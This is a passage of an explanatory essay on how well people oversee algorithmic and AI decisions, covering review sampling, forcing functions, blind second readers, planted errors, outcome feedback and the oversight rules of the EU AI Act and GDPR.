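| Doctor right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Doctor wrong | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the system agree on 800 cases and disagree on 200. If a colleague reviews every disagreement and always finds the right answer, the clinic still acts on 150 wrong answers that the two agreed on, because nobody reviewed them. These make up half of the doctor's errors and three-quarters of the system's.

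If their errors were independent, the two would disagree on 380 cases and share only 60 errors. The overlap therefore makes the review less work but also less useful. A manager who sees few disagreements may think that the system is working well.

### Sampling the agreements

The clinic therefore needs to review some agreements too. A random tenth of them, or 80 cases, would contain about 15 shared errors. Correcting those would leave another 135, so a small sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. From this sample, the clinic could estimate that between 10% and 27% of its agreed answers are wrong, which it could not do from the disagreements.

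The clinic can prevent more harm with the same 80 reviews if it chooses them by how much harm an error would do. Suppose that a mistake in 100 of the 800 agreements would do 20 times as much harm as one in the other 700, and that errors are equally common in both groups. A random sample would uncover about 15 errors, and so would a sample of only the serious cases, but the errors found in the second sample would account for about six times as much harm. The clinic should still review a few of the other cases, because otherwise it would not notice if errors there became more common.

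Which agreements between a person and an algorithm most need checking depends on which error would be worse. If missing an illness is worse than a false alarm, a clinic should concentrate on patients whom both the doctor and the system cleared. A police force should concentrate on people whom both the detective and the software picked out, because the worse error there is to suspect an innocent person.

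### What each safeguard can do

Sampling determines which cases people review, but reviewers may still miss errors. The table lists several ways organisations can help them notice errors. It combines experimental results with inference, and most of the experiments tested a safeguard against only one kind of bias.

| Safeguard | Effect on confirmation bias | Effect on complacency | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
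| Own judgment before the output | May make it worse | Helps | Time on every case |
| Delayed output, or output on request | Uncertain | Probably helps | Waiting, and some good advice lost |
| Second reader who cannot see the first result | Helps | Little | A second person's time |
| Planted errors | Little | Helps | Extra cases and more false alarms |
| Outcome feedback | Helps | Helps if errors come to light | Long waits and missing outcomes |
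| Training | Uncertain | Helps with wrong outputs, less with silence | Time away from work |

### Judging before seeing the output

A doctor who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's cannot simply adopt the system's answer, and she has something to compare it with. She also has to look at every patient, which makes it harder to start accepting scores without checking them.

A number influences people less when they see it late, even if they have not yet committed to an answer. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after reading background information and seeing an anchoring figure. On a scale where the anchor is 0 and the true value is 100, the average estimate was about 51 when the anchor came before the information and 68 when it came after. The later anchor still had a considerable effect. The paper's figures are inconsistent,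 however, because its averages imply a difference about 50% larger than the effect size it states.

*Thinking Twice* (2026) tested how the timing of access to generative AI affected problem solving in 130 people. Those who tried a problem alone before using the AI did better than people who had no AI and people who had it from the start. They also wrote more prompts. The researchers take the improvement from first to final answers as a sign of a shift from intuition to analysis, but the AI's help alone could have improved the answers. Those who started alone also had two attempts at each problem, which may itself have helped.

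A drawback of asking for an early judgment is that people tend to defend a view they have recorded. The Swedish physicians in Rosenbacke's study kept their first answer about seven times in ten when the AI contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. If the doctor in the table did the same, she would end with 730 right answers, compared with 800 if she always followed the system. Recording her answer first would have protected her from some of the system's errors but left more of her own uncorrected.

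Having a clinician write down her answer before she sees the system's does not correct the 150 errors they share. When the system gives the same wrong answer, she becomes surer of it. A clinic might make her less attached to her first answer by asking for a probability instead of a verdict, since she can move from 40% to 60% without admitting a mistake, but researchers would have to test this.

Time pressure also weakens the protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' AI-assisted estimates with their independent ones. In the assisted estimates, the experts' own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's advice 0.41, but under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The paper calls the AI's influence anchoring, although giving good advice a weight of about half can be sensible.

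### Delays and outputs on request

A cognitive forcing function is a measure that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. Clinicians have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such functions with 199 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.

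A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but missed the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing versions, workers had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows the share of questions on which workers picked the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two.

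| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Each list had about ten ingredients, so people who were immediately shown the wrong suggestion did no better than someone choosing at random. Forcing more than tripled the success rate on these questions, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference.

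The last row suggests why. Forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right, which were three times as common as those it got wrong. The loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 20% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the same effects on each type of question would lower overall accuracy by about four points. Forcing would then make sense only where following a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one.

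The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which to choose. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases, while a button adds almost no time but lets a busy person click it immediately. The researchers expected the wait to work because people would form a hypothesis and then check whether the explanation supported it. Confirmation bias works the same way, so people who wait could resist the AI's errors but still hold on to their own.

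Workers found the forcing versions more complex, and people tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least from the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. This holds for the full task, which included finding the best replacement. But both groups improved by nearly the same amount at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoyed thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the others.

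Another common proposal is to ask people to give reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that it helps to make users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three versions Buçinca and colleagues tested did this. A preliminary experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, comes closer. They asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model. Those who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, which looks better but is still no improvement on copying the model.

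### When checking makes people surer of an error

Participants had much more time in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to assess 48 answers by an older version of GPT-4. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

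For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read the model's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. After the research, they were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

A checker who weighed the evidence soundly would, on average, become less sure of wrong answers. Suppose that her research contradicts 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she starts out 75% sure of an answer, she should become 78% sure if she finds no contradiction and 43% sure if she finds one. Across the wrong answers, her average confidence would fall to 71%.

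Judging by their written comments, many participants seem to have gone wrong by becoming more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model. Someone who is not a lawyer or surgeon will often miss a contradiction in a 20-minute search. One participant leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a good reason to start out fairly confident, but it doesn't justify becoming more confident after an inconclusive search.

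The research helped somewhat, since participants moved further towards the model's right answers than towards its wrong ones. But after roughly 16 hours of research each, they ended with about 74% of questions right, no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Half of them also received research questions the model had written to help people check its answer. This group did no better overall, and experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions on the model's wrong answers were likely to help.

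Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias towards a belief that came from the model. But everyone in the experiment saw the model's answer before doing their research, so the experiment cannot show what they would have concluded from the same search without seeing that answer. Misleading web pages could also have raised confidence in some of the 12 wrong answers. A group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answers would have separated the two causes.

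Their reanalysis of a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) gives another reason for caution. In that study, people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people could check the model effectively. On the factual questions, though, those who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and people who sent none did best. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But people could also have beaten the model by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. That strategy catches none of the model's errors on questions people can't answer themselves, where they most need to catch them.

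### A second reader who cannot see the first result

The surest way to stop an output from influencing a check is to hide it from the checker. Suppose the clinic gives all 800 agreed cases to another doctor, who has not seen the earlier conclusions and is right 70% of the time. If her errors were unrelated to the earlier ones, she would contradict 105 of the 150 shared errors and 195 of the 650 right answers, so the clinic would have to settle 300 disputes to correct 105 errors.

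She would probably expose fewer, because cases that mislead both a doctor and a system tend to be hard for everyone. If she were right on only 40% of them, she would expose 60. If she could also see that the others had agreed, and kept half of her objections to herself, she would expose 30.

An organisation can easily reveal the system's result to a checker by accident. A checker who receives only flagged cases knows what the system decided, so the organisation has to include unflagged cases as well. Recchia and colleagues point out that a checker who hasn't seen a powerful system's answer may still guess it and lean towards it.

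Hiding the result counters both confirmation bias and automation bias, but it does not make readers more diligent. In Skitka's flying task, two people watching the same aid caught about as few of its errors as one person did, perhaps because each relied on the other. A service could assign second readings without telling either reader which cases have one. Because it would still pay for both readings, a service with a limited budget may do best to order second readings only for a small sample of agreements and for all of the most serious cases.

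### Planted errors

People grow more complacent when they check for months and find no errors. An organisation can counter this by adding cases with known errors to the normal work and telling people afterwards which ones they missed. The feedback appears to matter. One visible failure made students in Manzey and colleagues' study check more thoroughly, whereas three early errors that nobody pointed out had no clear effect on participants in Beck and colleagues' study.

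Planted errors also help measure how well a reviewer checks. Suppose she catches 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%. If she finds 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 16, and she missed about four. Without the planted errors, a manager could not tell whether she found only 12 because the system made few errors or because she missed many.

Planted errors overstate the share of real errors that checkers catch if the planted ones are easier to spot. Catching a misspelt figure shows that a checker is paying attention, but not that she would notice a wrong diagnosis that is plausible and matches her own. Planted errors therefore do little against confirmation bias unless the organisation takes them from errors that both a checker and the algorithm made, which it finds by reviewing samples of cases where the two agreed.

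Frequent planted errors can also make people overestimate how often real errors occur, and so reject more correct outputs. A cancer clinic might accept this because a few extra referrals do little harm compared with a missed cancer. In a system that identifies suspects, planted false matches could make detectives more cautious, which is useful, but planted misses could make them more willing to accuse. In any live system, someone has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

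### Outcomes and training

Outcome feedback shows people whether an output was right, so they have less need to judge its quality by whether it matches their own view. In Lu and Yin's experiment, a single accuracy figure was enough to stop people from treating agreement as a reason to rely on a model. But feedback also widened the racial gap in Green and Chen's study.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* reports a field experiment in which Tian Lu studied loan evaluators working with an accurate algorithm. Some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Excessive disagreement, however, made decisions worse. Lu varied the information on the screen,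 although the article's introduction presents the result as a benefit of encouraging evaluators to question the AI.

Lu recommends that banks set rules for overriding the algorithm and regularly review how overrides affect both kinds of error. A bank's ordinary records show which borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a review based on them will always make caution look better than it is. To measure both kinds of error, a bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, and accept some losses.

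The evidence for training is more limited. Students in Skitka's study who learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system did not announce. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that measures applied at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does. Training may be more useful when it covers the errors a particular system makes, because many of the errors reviewers miss come from rules they do not know.

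People also need a workable plan for checking results. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak points, concentrating on borderline marks or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two strategies direct effort to where errors are likely or matter most. The third may keep people motivated, but it could leave difficult answers unchecked.

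### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

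Knowing that an AI makes errors is a weak remedy by itself. Most of the unwarned participants in Vicente and Matute's second experiment noticed that the AI made errors but still copied many of them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a first judgment made before seeing the AI's output, a blind second reader or planted errors, so a provider has to work out what effective oversight means for its system.

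For remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Both people may just compare the faces again, so the rule would protect people better if one of them had to check evidence unrelated to appearance.

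These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and then the Council of member states approved changes to the act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act*. The later date will probably cover many medical systems, including some like the cancer calculator.

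The delay happened partly because European standards bodies missed two deadlines for technical standards on how companies can comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly bought time.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

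An organisation cannot avoid these rules by having an employee approve every score. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data-protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may then bind the agency that calculates the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

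Records of how many planted errors reviewers caught, or of what they concluded before seeing the score, would be better evidence of a meaningful review than the share of scores they approved.

British and EU rules on automated decisions are also diverging. Since February 2026, Britain has permitted most significant automated decisions if organisations provide safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU member states agreed their position on wider changes to the GDPR in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

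### Whether oversight rules give false reassurance

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though research suggests they mostly cannot. In his view, requiring oversight then makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employee who approved the output.

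The working conditions of many overseers support Green's argument. He has pointed out that they often have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School (2025), where he is a professor. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar doubt about American policies that treat a human reviewer as proof of accountability.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. Faas and colleagues cite four from Sterz and colleagues: overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. An employee with 15 seconds per case may lack the knowledge, and one whose manager discourages overrides lacks the power. Lu's loan evaluators show that people can improve on an accurate algorithm when they have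 useful information and intervene selectively.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 errors in 1,000 benefit decisions and a hurried reviewer catches 20 of them. If the agency will use the algorithm anyway, the reviewer is worth having. But if officials working alone would have made only 60 errors, and the agency adopted the algorithm because a human would check it, then relying on that check led to 80 errors, 20 more than before.

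Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human checks work before adopting them. Defenders of conditional oversight could accept much of this, since testing is the obvious way to find out whether their conditions hold. The two sides still disagree about what should happen without such evidence. Green would not let the agency go ahead, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.
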